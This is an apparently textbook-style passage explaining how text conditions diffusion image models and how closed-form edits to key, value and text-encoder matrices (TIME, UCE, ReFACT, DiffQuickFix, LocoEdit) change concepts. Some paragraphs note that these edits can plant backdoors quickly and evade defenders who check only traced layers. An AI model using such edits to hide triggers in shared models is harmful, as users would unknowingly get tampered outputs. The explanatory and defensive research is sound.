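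Changing a value can also change the attention maps in later layers, because it changes the features at a position and the next layer computes its queries from those features. In the example above, swapping the value of "cat" did not change the map in that layer, but it would probably change the maps in later layers. This may be why people who want to replace one object with another usually edit both kinds of matrix.

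Some evidence suggests that the values capture meaning more than exact wording. In *Semantic-level Backdoor Attack against Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, Chen, Jiang and colleagues (2026) compared 11 phrasings of one description. The phrasings were close together in CLIP's output and even closer after multiplication by the value matrices. This is a small sample, but if the result holds generally, an edit to these matrices that works for one phrasing should often work for others.

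### How many weights this involves

The key and value matrices make up a small part of the older models. The U-Net's configuration file determines how many there are. Hugging Face hosts this file for Stable Diffusion 1.2, which has the same layout as 1.5.

The U-Net shrinks the grid in several stages and then enlarges it again. Three of the four shrinking stages have two cross-attention layers each, the middle has one, and three of the four enlarging stages have three each. That makes 16 layers, which differ in the width of the features they work on:

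| Feature width | Layers while shrinking | In the middle | While enlarging | Total layers | Width × layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 320 | 2 | 0 | 3 | 5 | 1,600 |
| 640 | 2 | 0 | 3 | 5 | 3,200 |
| 1,280 | 2 | 1 | 3 | 6 | 7,680 |
| All | 6 | 1 | 9 | 16 | 12,480 |

A key matrix turns a text vector of 768 numbers into a vector of the layer's width, so a layer of width 320 needs $320 \times 768$ weights for its keys and the same number for its values. Over all the layers this gives

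$$12{,}480 \times 768 \times 2 = 19{,}169{,}280$$

The whole U-Net has 859,520,964 weights, according to the description of ferrotorch's *sd v1 5 unet*, a converted copy of the model. The share is 2.23%, consistent with the figure Wang and colleagues report.

The same calculation works for the two later U-Nets. A copy of the Stable Diffusion 2.1 configuration on Hugging Face lists the same feature widths, but the text vectors have 1,024 numbers. SDXL's configuration, also on Hugging Face, has only three stages in each direction and lists 1, 2 and 10 as the number of cross-attention layers stacked at each place. Sahiljain314, in *Discrepancy between number of transformer layers in config and paper*, noticed that the SDXL paper has 0 instead of 1, and a reply explains that the program ignores this entry because the stage has no cross-attention layers. That leaves 10 layers of width 640 and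 60 of width 1,280.

| Model | Cross-attention layers | Sum of widths | Text vector width | Key and value weights | Share of U-Net |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | 16 | 12,480 | 768 | 19.2 million | 2.2% |
| Stable Diffusion 2.1 | 16 | 12,480 | 1,024 | 25.6 million | 3.0% |
| SDXL | 70 | 83,200 | 2,048 | 340.8 million | about 13% |

SDXL has almost 18 times as many of these weights as Stable Diffusion 1.5. At two bytes per weight, a file with all the altered matrices would take about 38 MB for Stable Diffusion 1.5 and 682 MB for SDXL. The larger number does not necessarily make SDXL harder to edit, because a formula that treats each matrix separately takes little extra computing time to change 140 matrices instead of 32. The claim that an edit "changes only 2.2% of the weights" applies to Stable Diffusion 1.5, not to U-Nets in general.

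### Joint attention

Esser and colleagues argued that cross-attention is not ideal because it feeds the denoiser a fixed text representation. Their design for Stable Diffusion 3, the multimodal diffusion transformer (MM-DiT), treats text and image as two token sequences and updates both.

For an image of 1,024 by 1,024 pixels, the autoencoder produces a latent of 128 by 128 positions. The model cuts this into patches of two by two, which gives 4,096 image tokens. With the 154 text tokens, that makes 4,250 in all. A learned layer brings the text and image vectors to the same width. They then pass through a stack of blocks, and the attention part of each block works as follows:

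1. The text tokens and the image tokens get their queries, keys and values from separate matrices. If $X_T$ and $X_I$ hold the text and image vectors as rows, the text keys are $X_T W_K^T$ and the image keys are $X_I W_K^I$, where the superscripts $T$ and $I$ stand for text and image.
2. The program joins the two sets of queries into one list, and does the same with the keys and the values:

$$Q = \begin{bmatrix} X_T W_Q^T \\ X_I W_Q^I \end{bmatrix}, \qquad K = \begin{bmatrix} X_T W_K^T \\ X_I W_K^I \end{bmatrix}, \qquad V = \begin{bmatrix} X_T W_V^T \\ X_I W_V^I \end{bmatrix}$$

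3. It applies the attention formula once to the joined lists, so every token can draw information from every other token.
4. It splits the result into a text part and an image part and adds each to the vectors it came from. Each part then goes through further layers of its own, and the next block starts from the updated vectors.

*TIDE* (2026) gives the formulas in this form and lists Stable Diffusion 3, FLUX.1 and Qwen-Image among the models built on diffusion transformers. FLUX.1 keeps separate weights for text and image in its first 19 blocks. In the next 38 blocks, text and image tokens share one set of weights, but the text vectors continue to change.

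Esser and colleagues compared this design with three others on the same training data: a transformer with one set of weights for text and image tokens, a transformer with cross-attention, and a hybrid of U-Net and transformer. Their design had the best validation loss, CLIP score and FID. The second set of weights also makes the model larger, which may explain part of the gain. Adding a third set, so that CLIP and T5 tokens each had their own, improved results only slightly, and they left it out.

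*Seg4Diff* (2025) divides joint attention into four kinds of interaction, depending on whether the query and the key come from the image or the text. The weights between image queries and text keys correspond to the cross-attention maps in earlier models. At the image size above, they make up $4{,}096 \times 154$ of the $4{,}250^2$ weights in each head, or about 3.5%. Seg4Diff uses the attention in these models for segmentation, outlining objects named in words, so the maps evidently still contain information about where things are.

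However, they differ somewhat from cross-attention maps. In cross-attention, the weights at an image position add up to 1 over the text tokens, while in joint attention they add up to 1 over text and image tokens together. Suppose the position in the earlier example could also attend to two image tokens with scaled products of 2 and 1. The exponentials would then add up to 21.21, and the weight of "cat" would fall from 0.665 to 0.348, even though its key and the query are unchanged. A low weight on a word can therefore just mean that the position is attending to image tokens as well. A method that relies on cross-attention maps needs adjusting before it can work with joint attention. *Exploring Multimodal Diffusion Transformers for Enhanced Prompt-based Image Editing* (2025) analyses the attention in these models and presents a new editing method designed for them.

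In joint attention, text tokens also attend to each other, so words can keep exchanging information after they leave the encoder. Even the first block can give an early word information from later ones, which CLIP's causal attention prevents. Text tokens also attend to the image. *Diagnosing and Correcting Concept Omission in Multimodal Diffusion Transformers* (2026) infers from this that the text vectors come to contain information about the picture as it forms, which later blocks can use to refine it. In a U-Net, information flows only from the text to the image.

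Imagen had already taken a small step in this direction. Some of its attention layers join the text keys and values to those of the image positions, so each image query divides its attention weight between text and image there too. But only the image positions have queries, and the text vectors stay fixed.

### How the pooled embedding scales features

In Stable Diffusion 3, the pooled embedding does not take part in attention. A small network combines it with the step number and computes from them a set of scales and shifts for each block. Before attention, the block normalises each token's vector $x$ and applies them:

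$$\tilde{x} = (1 + \gamma) \odot \text{LN}(x) + \beta$$

LN, or layer normalisation, brings the entries of a vector to mean 0 and a standard spread, and $\odot$ multiplies two vectors entry by entry. The scale $\gamma$ and the shift $\beta$ have one number per feature. A third vector, $\alpha$, controls how much of the attention output $o$ the block adds back:

$$x \leftarrow x + \alpha \odot o$$

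The textbook *Generative Models* (2026) notes that text tokens and image tokens have separate parameters for both operations. Within each group, every token gets the same $\gamma$, $\beta$ and $\alpha$. The pooled embedding can therefore strengthen a feature across the whole picture, which seems suited to properties such as style or overall colour. It cannot directly place an object in the top left corner, although changing the features also affects the attention that follows.

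FLUX.1 works the same way. In Qwen-Image and FLUX.2, which have no pooled embedding, the prompt does not affect the scaling.

SDXL has a simpler version of this route. Its configuration shows an extra input of 2,816 numbers: 1,280 from the pooled embedding, and 256 for each of six values describing image size and cropping. The U-Net combines this input with the step number and adds the result to the features in its convolutional layers. Stable Diffusion 2.1's configuration has no such input. An edit to only the key and value matrices therefore covers every way the prompt affects the image in 1.5 and 2.1, but in SDXL the original prompt still has some influence through the pooled embedding.

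### What this means for editing

In a U-Net, the key of a token in layer $l$ is always $W_k^{(l)} c_j$, and its value is $W_v^{(l)} c_j$. Both are fixed linear functions of the encoder's output. They don't depend on the picture, the initial noise or the step. Anyone who has the weights can therefore find out exactly what every layer receives for "zebra" without generating an image. To make "cat" produce those keys and values, they need matrices $W^*$ with

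$$W^* c_{\text{cat}} \approx W c_{\text{zebra}}$$

This is a linear least-squares problem, which is why closed-form edits are possible. Wang and colleagues can place a backdoor this way in about a second on one consumer graphics card.

The same linearity causes side effects. A key matrix has no separate entry for each word, so adding $\Delta$ to it changes every token's key by $\Delta c_j$, which is small only if $\Delta$ has little effect in the direction of $c_j$. Tewel and colleagues point out that the encoder has already mixed information between words before the vectors reach the cross-attention layers. An edit aimed at "Hugsy" therefore also alters the keys and values of neighbouring words, to the extent that their vectors contain a component of Hugsy's. Editing methods usually add conditions to protect other words, but how well these work has to be tested.

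Under joint attention, the simple relation holds at best approximately, and only in the first block. It is not exact there because the model normalises and scales the text vectors before multiplying them by the key and value matrices, and the scales depend on the step number and often on the pooled embedding. Some versions also normalise the queries and keys afterwards. From the second block on, the text vectors contain information from the image. The vector for "cat" in block 10 differs for every initial noise and every step, so there is no single $c_{\text{cat}}$ to put into the equation. *Rare Text Semantics Were Always There in Your Diffusion Transformer* (2025) treats this gradual change of the text vectors as a main difference from U-Nets.

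Only a small part of the largest model in Esser and colleagues' paper can still be edited directly. The model has 38 blocks with vectors of 2,432 numbers and about 8 billion weights. Its key and value matrices for text have $2 \times 2{,}432^2 \times 38$ weights, or about 450 million, which is 5.6% of the model. Those in the first block have 11.8 million, or 0.15%. An attacker can still train any of these weights on examples, or collect typical text vectors from later blocks by running the model many times and fit an edit to them. Neither method is as exact as the calculation for a U-Net. The one other linear step that someone could edit directly is the layer that brings the encoder's output to the width of the blocks. Everything in the denoiser that uses the text sequence depends on that layer, so changing it is closer to altering the text encoder than to editing individual keys and values.

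A transformer denoiser can still be open to such edits. PixArt-α, released in 2023, and NVIDIA's later Sana are both diffusion transformers that keep cross-attention. Each passes the encoder's output through a small network, then gives the resulting text vectors to every block. Because this network is nonlinear, the keys are linear functions of its output rather than of the encoder's. Its output is also fixed for a given prompt, so someone could use those vectors in the equation instead.

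## Locating a concept and editing it in the text encoder

Editing the key and value matrices changes how the denoiser uses the text embedding, while editing the text encoder changes the embedding itself. The encoder in Stable Diffusion 1 has 12 layers with several matrices each, so anyone editing "Van Gogh" there has to choose a matrix. Researchers have tried to choose it by first finding where the model stores what it has learned about the concept. Both the search method and the editing formula come from research on language models, where *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (2022) used them to find and change facts.

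### Causal tracing

Basu, Zhao and colleagues (2023), in *Localizing and Editing Knowledge in Text-to-Image Generative Models*, adapted the search method, causal tracing, to Stable Diffusion 1.4. For the prompt "a house in the style of Van Gogh" it works as follows:

1. The clean model generates a picture, and the program saves the output of every layer.
2. The program adds random noise to the starting vectors of "Van Gogh" and generates again. The new picture no longer follows the prompt.
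3. It repeats the corrupted run but replaces the output of one layer with the saved, clean output. It does this for each layer in turn.

If restoring that layer brings the style back, the researchers call it a causal state. They measured this with the CLIP score between the restored picture and the original caption, using a threshold based on human ratings of a small set of prompts. They restored one layer at one token in the text encoder, and one layer at every denoising step in the U-Net. They traced objects, styles, colours and actions, with 560 captions for style alone.

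For all four attributes, the text encoder's only causal state was the first self-attention layer at the last token of the subject ("Gogh" in the example, if it is a single token). In GPT models, tracing had pointed to feed-forward layers in the middle of the network. The U-Net had many causal states spread over its 70 layers, and they differed between attributes. Its first self-attention layer mattered for style but not for objects, colours or actions. Most cross-attention layers were not causal, although the prompt enters this U-Net only through cross-attention.

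Tracing finds layers whose output can repair the picture, even if the model stores nothing in them, which makes that last result less surprising. In a further test, Basu and colleagues restored one layer and replaced the whole text embedding with noise in every cross-attention layer after it. Restoring a single convolutional layer near the start of the U-Net still brought the right object back, presumably because its clean output already contained what earlier cross-attention layers had taken from the prompt.

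### DiffQuickFix

Since only one layer of the encoder stood out, Basu and colleagues edited that layer. Their method, DiffQuickFix, changes the output matrix of the first self-attention layer, which transforms the attention result before the layer adds it back to the token's vector. To remove Van Gogh's style, it pairs captions that mention the painter with captions that say "painting". Let $k_i$ be the vector that reaches the matrix for the original caption in pair $i$, and $v_i$ the vector that the unedited matrix $W_0$ outputs for the replacement caption. The new matrix $W$ minimises

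$$\sum_i \lVert W k_i - v_i\rVert^2 + \lambda\lVert W - W_0\rVert^2$$

The first term asks for the new outputs and the second keeps $W$ close to the original. Setting the derivative to zero gives the solution directly:

$$W = \Big(\lambda W_0 + \sum_i v_i k_i^T\Big)\Big(\lambda I + \sum_i k_i k_i^T\Big)^{-1}$$

The calculation takes less than a second, which the researchers report is 1,000 times faster than removing a concept by fine-tuning. They also used the method to correct outdated facts, such as who is president of the United States. With CLIP scores multiplied by 100 as before, the score for the outdated answer fell from 28 to 23 and that for the correct one rose from 22 to 29. When they removed 50 artists' styles at once, the average score against the artists' names fell from 29 to 21. Scores for unedited concepts hardly changed.

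The edit changes the text encoder, so the U-Net can still produce Van Gogh's style. The prompt "Starry Night painting", which doesn't contain any part of his name, still produced it. After an edit that replaced the Eiffel Tower with the Taj Mahal, the tower still appeared in pictures of Paris scenery. Basu and colleagues also warn that someone with the weights could bring a concept back by fine-tuning only the text encoder. On Stable Diffusion 1, it is even easier to put the original encoder file back.

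### Other models, other answers

Tracing gave the same result for Stable Diffusion 2.1 but not for later models. Basu, Rezaei and colleagues (2024), in *On Mechanistic Knowledge Localization in Text-to-Image Generative Models*, found no single causal state in the text encoders of SDXL or of DeepFloyd, an image model that uses T5. They suggest that such a state arises only when a model uses one CLIP encoder by itself. In SDXL, restoring a layer in one encoder may leave the other encoder's output corrupted, but that would not explain the DeepFloyd result.

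They therefore tried a different test, LocoGen, on the cross-attention layers. Most layers receive the original prompt, such as "a house in the style of Van Gogh", while a few neighbouring ones receive "a painting". If the style disappears, LocoGen counts those few layers as the ones controlling it. The method tests every group of neighbouring layers of a given size to find the smallest size that works.

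| Image model | Causal states in the text encoder | Causal states in the U-Net | Controlling cross-attention layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | first self-attention layer | many | 2 of 16, starting at layer 6 for objects and facts, 8 for style |
| Stable Diffusion 2.1 | first self-attention layer | many | 2 or 3 of 16, starting at layer 7 for facts, 8 for objects and style |
| SDXL | no single one | about 5% of layers | 3 to 5 of 70, starting at layer 15 for objects, 45 for facts and style |
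| DeepFloyd | no single one | no strong ones | 3, but which ones depends on the prompt |

The two papers test cross-attention in different ways, which could explain why they seem to disagree about it. Suppose a style appears only when two neighbouring layers both receive the prompt naming it. Tracing would miss both layers, because restoring only one would not bring the style back. LocoGen would find them, because feeding a neutral prompt to the pair would remove the style.

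The evidence for LocoGen's layers is weaker than the paper's main figure suggests. Five people compared 132 pairs of pictures, and the paper reports that they confirmed the effect in 92.58% of cases. This figure counts any rating above 1 as confirmation, on a scale from 1 ("not removed") to 5. Ratings were at least 4 in 87% of cases for facts, 62% for objects and only 37.5% for style.

LocoEdit, the editing method in the same paper, changes the key and value matrices in only the controlling layers. It worked on the Stable Diffusion models, including SDXL, though it weakened styles less in 2.1 and SDXL than in 1.5. It failed on DeepFloyd, even though LocoGen had found layers to edit. The method changes how the model reads the last token of the subject. That usually works with CLIP's causal attention, but in DeepFloyd's T5 encoder the tokens after the subject also contain essential information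 about it, and the edit did not change how the model reads those tokens.

Diffusion transformers bring a third way of searching. Zarei, Basu and colleagues (2025), in *Localizing Knowledge in Diffusion Transformers*, measure how much a prompt token adds to the image tokens in each block. With the attention weight $a_{ij}$ and value $v_j$ from the previous section, and the output matrix $W_o$, the contribution of token $j$ at image position $i$ is

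$$\text{cont}_{ij} = \Big\lVert \sum_h W_o^{(h)}\, a_{ij}^{(h)}\, v_j^{(h)} \Big\rVert$$

where $h$ runs over the attention heads. A token that gets a lot of attention but has a small value therefore counts for little. Zarei and colleagues average this over positions, prompts and random seeds, and rank the blocks. They then check the ranking as LocoGen does, by giving the top blocks a neutral prompt. In FLUX.1, where the text vectors change from block to block, they run the neutral prompt through the model separately and copy its text vectors into the chosen blocks.

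No common location for concepts emerged across Sana (10 blocks), PixArt-α (28) and FLUX.1 (57). Sana concentrates most concepts in a few blocks, while PixArt-α spreads them more widely. In FLUX.1, using neutral text in just two blocks noticeably weakened copyrighted characters, but animals were spread over many more blocks. Concepts also differed within a single category. In PixArt-α, four blocks were enough to suppress about 80% of the artists' styles, but Van Gogh's needed about 12.

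Zarei and colleagues then fine-tuned PixArt-α to forget 30 artists' styles. Training only the five top-ranked blocks for each style removed it about as well as training the whole model, did less damage to other concepts, and used about 30% less memory. They did not repeat this on FLUX.1, so it is unclear how well localised forgetting works under joint attention.

### Deriving the rank-one edit

Arad, Orgad and Belinkov (2023), in *ReFACT*, also edit the text encoder, but they change a feed-forward layer, the part of each transformer layer that processes every token's vector separately. It multiplies the vector by one matrix, applies a nonlinear function, and multiplies the result by a second matrix $W$. ReFACT treats $W$ as a store of key-value pairs, where the key is the vector $k$ that reaches $W$ and the value is the output $Wk$. These are unrelated to the keys and values in attention.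 *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in Mamba* (2024) applies the same edit to a language model that is not a transformer, on the grounds that any linear map can serve as such a store.

An editor wants a new matrix $W + \Delta$ that returns a chosen value $v_*$ for the key $k_*$ and otherwise behaves as before. Let $k_1, k_2, \dots$ be keys from ordinary text. The editor looks for the $\Delta$ that changes their outputs least:

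$$\min_\Delta \sum_i \lVert \Delta k_i\rVert^2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad (W+\Delta)k_* = v_*$$

Let $C = \sum_i k_i k_i^T$, which records the directions in which ordinary keys point. The sum then equals $\text{Tr}(\Delta C \Delta^T)$. With a vector of Lagrange multipliers $\mu$ for the condition, setting the derivative to zero gives $\Delta C = \mu k_*^T$, so

$$\Delta = \mu\,(C^{-1}k_*)^T$$

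The condition requires $\Delta k_* = v_* - Wk_*$, and this determines $\mu$:

$$\Delta = u\,p^T, \qquad p = C^{-1}k_*, \qquad u = \frac{v_* - Wk_*}{p^T k_*}$$

The product of a column $u$ and a row $p^T$ is an outer product (many papers write it as $uv^T$), which is a rank-one matrix. Its effect on any key $k$ is $u\,(p^T k)$, so the output moves along $u$ by an amount that depends on how well $k$ matches $p$.

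A two-dimensional example shows why $C$ matters. Suppose the first entry of a value means fur and the second means stripes, and

$$W = \begin{pmatrix} 2 & 0\\ 0 & 0\end{pmatrix}, \qquad k_{\text{cat}} = \begin{pmatrix}1\\0\end{pmatrix}, \qquad k_{\text{dog}} = \begin{pmatrix}1\\1\end{pmatrix}$$

Both animals now get the value $(2, 0)$, which is plain fur. We want "cat" to give $(0, 2)$, so the output for that key has to change by $(-2, 2)$. If the ordinary keys are one "cat" and one "dog", then

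$$C = \begin{pmatrix}2&1\\1&1\end{pmatrix}, \qquad C^{-1} = \begin{pmatrix}1&-1\\-1&2\end{pmatrix}, \qquad p = C^{-1}k_{\text{cat}} = \begin{pmatrix}1\\-1\end{pmatrix}$$

Since $p^T k_{\text{cat}} = 1$, we have $u = (-2, 2)$ and

$$\Delta = \begin{pmatrix}-2&2\\2&-2\end{pmatrix}, \qquad W + \Delta = \begin{pmatrix}0&2\\2&-2\end{pmatrix}$$

The new matrix gives "cat" the value $(0, 2)$ and leaves "dog" at $(2, 0)$. If we had ignored $C$ and used $p = k_{\text{cat}}$, "dog" would also have become $(0, 2)$, because its key has the same first entry as the key for "cat". The edit also changes related words. If "kitten" has the key $(1, 0.2)$, its value goes from $(2, 0)$ to $(0.4, 1.6)$, which is mostly stripes.

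Keys in Stable Diffusion 1's encoder have 3,072 entries, and there are far more possible keys than that, so no edit can protect every one exactly. ReFACT estimates $C$ from Wikipedia text, so it protects keys in proportion to their weight in that text. The matrix it changes has about 2.4 million weights, or 0.24% of the text encoder and U-Net together, but the change is rank-one, so the $768 + 3{,}072$ numbers in $u$ and $p$ fully describe it. *Tracing and Reversing Edits in LLMs* (2025) uses this rank-one property to identify edited layers in language models.

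With a single caption pair, DiffQuickFix also makes a rank-one change, but it uses $k_*$ in place of $C^{-1}k_*$, and $\lambda$ keeps the output slightly short of its target. The methods differ more in how they choose the new value.

### How ReFACT chooses the key and the value

To make "the President of the United States" produce Joe Biden instead of Donald Trump, ReFACT computes a key for the phrase. It runs several prompts containing the phrase through the encoder and averages the keys at the last subject token, "States".

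DiffQuickFix takes its new value from the replacement caption, while ReFACT searches for one by gradient descent. ReFACT adjusts the chosen layer's output at "States" so that the encoder's final vector at the end marker is close to the one for "Joe Biden" and far from those for "Donald Trump" and for unrelated captions such as "a cat". It then writes the resulting value, $v_*$, into $W$ with the formula above. The search makes ReFACT slower, at up to two minutes per edit on a data-centre graphics card.

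Arad and colleagues tried an ordinary search that only matched "Joe Biden", without the captions to avoid, and found it less effective.

### How well it works

Arad and colleagues tested ReFACT on Stable Diffusion 1.4 with two sets of edits. The first came from TIME, an earlier method that edits key and value matrices. Its edits change default assumptions, such as making roses blue. They built the second set, RoAD, which has 100 edits that give a role to a different person or replace one object with another. They kept 90 of these for the final test. Each RoAD edit comes with five related prompts whose images should change ("the Prince of Wales in the park") and five nearby ones whose images should not ("Prince Harry"). For every edit, they started from a clean model and generated 25 images per prompt. They then used a separate, larger CLIP model to classify each image as closer to the old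 description or the new one.

| Edits | Model | Edited prompt changed | Related prompts changed | Nearby prompts unaffected | FID |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TIME set | unedited | 4.3% | 6.2% | 95.7% | 12.67 |
| | TIME | 83.2% | 64.1% | 76.0% | 12.10 |
| | ReFACT | 98.2% | 88.0% | 79.2% | 12.48 |
| RoAD | unedited | 1.2% | 3.8% | 99.4% | 12.67 |
| | TIME | 52.2% | 42.7% | 75.4% | 17.56 |
| | ReFACT | 93.4% | 86.8% | 95.4% | 12.47 |

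The edits carry over to other wordings. After an edit to "Canada's Prime Minister", images for prompts with "PM" changed too, and an edit to "apple" also affected "Granny Smith". The comparison on RoAD is somewhat unfair to TIME, which had to be adapted because it is designed for old and new prompts that share words.

ReFACT's weak point is nearby prompts, where its share of correct results on the TIME set is more than 16 percentage points lower than the unedited model's. The judge may also miss some damage because it only chooses between two descriptions. When the researchers edited a celebrity to wear glasses, the whole face changed, and a test that checks only for glasses would count that as a success. TIME kept more of the face intact.

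Making 90 edits one after another worked almost as well as making each on a clean model, though a few early edits faded. Fine-tuning the same matrix worked much less well. After the matrix was fine-tuned to turn the Tower of Pisa into the Eiffel Tower, the prompt "a couple in front of the Tower of Pisa" produced a tower without the couple, and even "the Statue of Liberty" produced the Eiffel Tower.

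An attacker would also want precise, lasting edits that survive rewording. Arad and colleagues acknowledge that people could use their method to plant harmful content, and TWIST uses a rank-one edit to plant its backdoor.

### Whether to edit the layer that tracing finds

DiffQuickFix worked only at the traced layer. When Basu and colleagues applied the same edit to any of the other 11 self-attention layers, the images changed little. ReFACT, by contrast, worked at every layer Arad and colleagues tried, which were the first 11 feed-forward layers. On the RoAD edits set aside for tuning, the edit changed at least 99.6% of images for the edited prompt, whichever layer they used. Layer 7 gave the best overall balance on RoAD and layer 9 on the TIME set, counting from 0. This comparison used only ten RoAD edits, so small differences between layers mean little, but there is no sign that the first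 layer is special.

The choice of value probably explains much of this. DiffQuickFix gives a layer the output it would have had for the replacement caption. In a deep layer, that output adds only a little to a vector that already encodes "Van Gogh". ReFACT searches for an output that produces the desired final encoding, so it can compensate for the effects of earlier layers. The two methods also edit different parts of the layer, which may also matter, and nobody seems to have tested these explanations separately.

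Language models show a similar split between where tracing locates a fact and where edits work well. In GPT, edits generalised best around the 18th layer, which *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* presents as confirming the tracing results. *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (2023) challenges that reading and reports surprising differences between the two locations.

The other search methods also don't reliably find the best place to edit. Zarei and colleagues compared their ranking with an exhaustive trial of all groups of six neighbouring blocks in PixArt-α. The best group lowered the CLIP score for an artist's style from 22.6 to 20.2, and the six top-ranked blocks lowered it to 20.6. Their method was about 28 times faster, so it is a good shortcut, but trying the layers one by one is better when that is feasible. Checking only the traced layer of a downloaded encoder is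 not enough for a defender, because the ReFACT result means a working edit could be in almost any layer.

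## Editing concepts in the key and value matrices

An editor can change the key and value matrices of the U-Net, one step after the text encoder, instead of the text encoder itself. Stable Diffusion 1 has 32 of these matrices. They are all linear, so the editor can apply one formula to each without finding where the model stores a concept. The formula comes from TIME, the method that Arad and colleagues compared with ReFACT. Other researchers have since adapted it to erase concepts and, in EvilEdit, to plant backdoors.

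### Deriving the formula

Orgad, Kawar and Belinkov (2023), in *Editing Implicit Assumptions in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, developed TIME, which takes a source prompt, such as "a pack of roses", and a destination prompt, such as "a pack of blue roses". TIME pairs the tokens that occur in both prompts and discards the vector for "blue". The edit still works because the encoder has already mixed some information about "blue" into the vector for "roses". This depends on word order because CLIP's attention is causal. In "a pack of roses that are blue", the vector for "roses" would be the same as in the source prompt, so pairing the two would change nothing.

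Take a single pair, with $c_1$ as the source vector and $c_2$ as the destination vector. If $W$ is the old matrix, the new matrix $W^*$ should minimise

$$\lVert W^*c_1 - Wc_2\rVert^2 + \lambda\lVert W^* - W\rVert^2$$

DiffQuickFix minimises the same kind of expression for a matrix in the text encoder, and $\lambda$ again keeps the new matrix close to the old one. Setting the derivative to zero gives

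$$(W^*c_1 - Wc_2)\,c_1^T + \lambda(W^* - W) = 0$$

Collecting the terms that contain $W^*$ on one side gives

$$W^*(\lambda I + c_1c_1^T) = \lambda W + Wc_2c_1^T$$

The bracket on the left has an inverse for any positive $\lambda$, so

$$W^* = (\lambda W + Wc_2c_1^T)(\lambda I + c_1c_1^T)^{-1}$$

With several pairs, the two products become sums over the pairs.

The inverse makes it hard to see what happens to other words. For a single pair, multiplying it out gives the new output for any text vector $x$:

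$$W^*x = Wx + \frac{c_1\cdot x}{\lambda + c_1\cdot c_1}\;W(c_2 - c_1)$$

As with ReFACT's rank-one edit, every output moves along one line, which here runs from the source's old output to the destination's. How far each output moves depends on how much $x$ overlaps with $c_1$.

### A worked example

Let $W$ be the identity matrix, $c_1 = (1,0)$, $c_2 = (0,1)$ and $\lambda = 0.1$. The fraction for $c_1$ itself is $1/1.1$, or about 0.91, and the new matrix is

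$$W^* \approx \begin{pmatrix}0.09 & 0\\ 0.91 & 1\end{pmatrix}$$

The source now maps to $(0.09, 0.91)$, which is nearly the destination. The vector $(0,1)$ has no overlap with the source and stays where it was. The vector $(0.6, 0.8)$ has an overlap of 0.6, so it moves to about $(0.05, 1.35)$. It loses almost all of its first component, although the edit did not target it.

If the source is "doctor" and the overlapping vector is "teacher", an edit that makes doctors female will probably affect teachers too. A larger $\lambda$ weakens the edit and this side effect by the same proportion. With $\lambda = 1$, the source reaches only $(0.5, 0.5)$, and the overlapping vector $(0.6, 0.8)$ moves to $(0.3, 1.1)$.

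### Side effects in practice

Orgad and colleagues wrote 147 edits and kept the 104 whose results Stable Diffusion 1.4 could already draw when prompted explicitly. The test works like the one for ReFACT, with 24 images per prompt. After "a dog" becomes "a green dog", for example, the model should draw green puppies but not green cats. The last column shows the unedited model's results when the edited and related prompts include the wanted attribute, which is roughly the best an edit could achieve.

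| | Unedited | TIME | Attribute in the prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Edited prompt changed | 10.5% | 88.1% | 98.1% |
| Related prompts changed | 12.3% | 69.0% | 94.7% |
| Nearby prompts unaffected | 90.1% | 68.3% | 90.1% |

The edit raised the share of wrong images for nearby prompts from a tenth to almost a third. Two overall measures did not show this damage. FID improved slightly, and the CLIP score on ordinary captions fell only from 31.24 to 30.88.

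Changing $\lambda$ makes less difference than the worked example suggests. On eight edits set aside for tuning, raising it from 0.1 to 10 lowered the share of images for related prompts that changed only from 67.8% to 65.9%. At 100,000 that share fell to 33.1%, and the share of images for nearby prompts that were correct rose from 65.4% to 74.5%. The effect of $\lambda$ depends on its size relative to $c_1 \cdot c_1$, so real text vectors are evidently much longer than those in the example. Editing only the value matrices had a milder effect than editing both kinds: 59.8% of images for related prompts changed, and 69.4% of those for nearby prompts were correct.

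Side effects add up when one calculation includes many edits. With 82 edits at once, Orgad and colleagues still changed 89% of the images for the edited prompts, but only 47% of the images for nearby prompts were correct. They had similar trouble balancing the sexes in pictures of 35 professions, where they measured imbalance from 0 (an even split) to 1 (a single sex). Editing one profession at a time, each with its own $\lambda$, lowered the average imbalance from 0.57 to 0.28. Editing all of them together lowered it only to 0.48, because making software developers more often female also made chief executives more often female. Some single edits also overshot, such as the one that took teachers from 85% female to 35%.

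### Protecting chosen concepts

TIME's second term resists changes in every direction equally. Gandikota, Orgad and colleagues (2023), in *Unified Concept Editing in Diffusion Models*, let the editor list the concepts to protect. Their method, UCE, has a set $E$ of concepts to edit, each with a vector $c_i$ and a wanted output $v_i$, and a set $P$ of concepts to preserve. It minimises

$$\sum_{i\in E}\lVert W^*c_i - v_i\rVert^2 + \sum_{j\in P}\lVert W^*c_j - Wc_j\rVert^2$$

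The same steps as before lead to

$$W^* = \Big(\sum_{i\in E} v_ic_i^T + \sum_{j\in P} Wc_jc_j^T\Big)\Big(\sum_{i\in E} c_ic_i^T + \sum_{j\in P} c_jc_j^T\Big)^{-1}$$

The second bracket is invertible only if its vectors span all 768 dimensions of the text embedding. To guarantee this, UCE also protects each coordinate axis. If it protects only the axes, each with weight $\lambda$, their terms sum to $\lambda I$ and the formula reduces to TIME's.

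The choice of $v_i$ determines what the edit does. UCE erases an artist's style by using the output for a general word such as "art", and suppresses nudity by using the output for an empty prompt. It balances the sexes in a profession by adding a small amount of the vector for "male" or "female" to the profession's own vector. It does this in rounds and protects each profession once its balance is close enough.

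The worked example also shows the cost of protection. All three rows below use $\lambda = 0.1$ for the axes.

| Protected vectors | (1, 0) maps to | (0.6, 0.8) maps to | (0, 1) maps to |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | (0.09, 0.91) | (0.05, 1.35) | (0, 1) |
| (0.6, 0.8) | (0.13, 0.87) | (0.53, 0.87) | (0.56, 0.44) |
| (0.6, 0.8) and (0, 1) | (0.25, 0.75) | (0.31, 1.09) | (0.21, 0.79) |

Protecting $(0.6, 0.8)$ brings it almost back to where it started, but $(0,1)$, which was safe before, now moves a long way. Protecting both weakens the edit and still leaves both somewhat away from where they started. In two dimensions, no direction allows the edit without disturbing something. A space of 768 dimensions has far more room, though many edits and protected concepts can use it up.

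Gandikota and colleagues found that when they erased ten artists, protecting 500 or more others left the remaining artists almost unaffected. They then took 1,000 artists, erased some and protected the rest. LPIPS in the table measures how different two images look, and is 0 for identical images. Here it compares the images that the original and edited models produce from the same prompt and noise.

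| Artists erased | CLIP score | FID | LPIPS |
|---|---|---|---|
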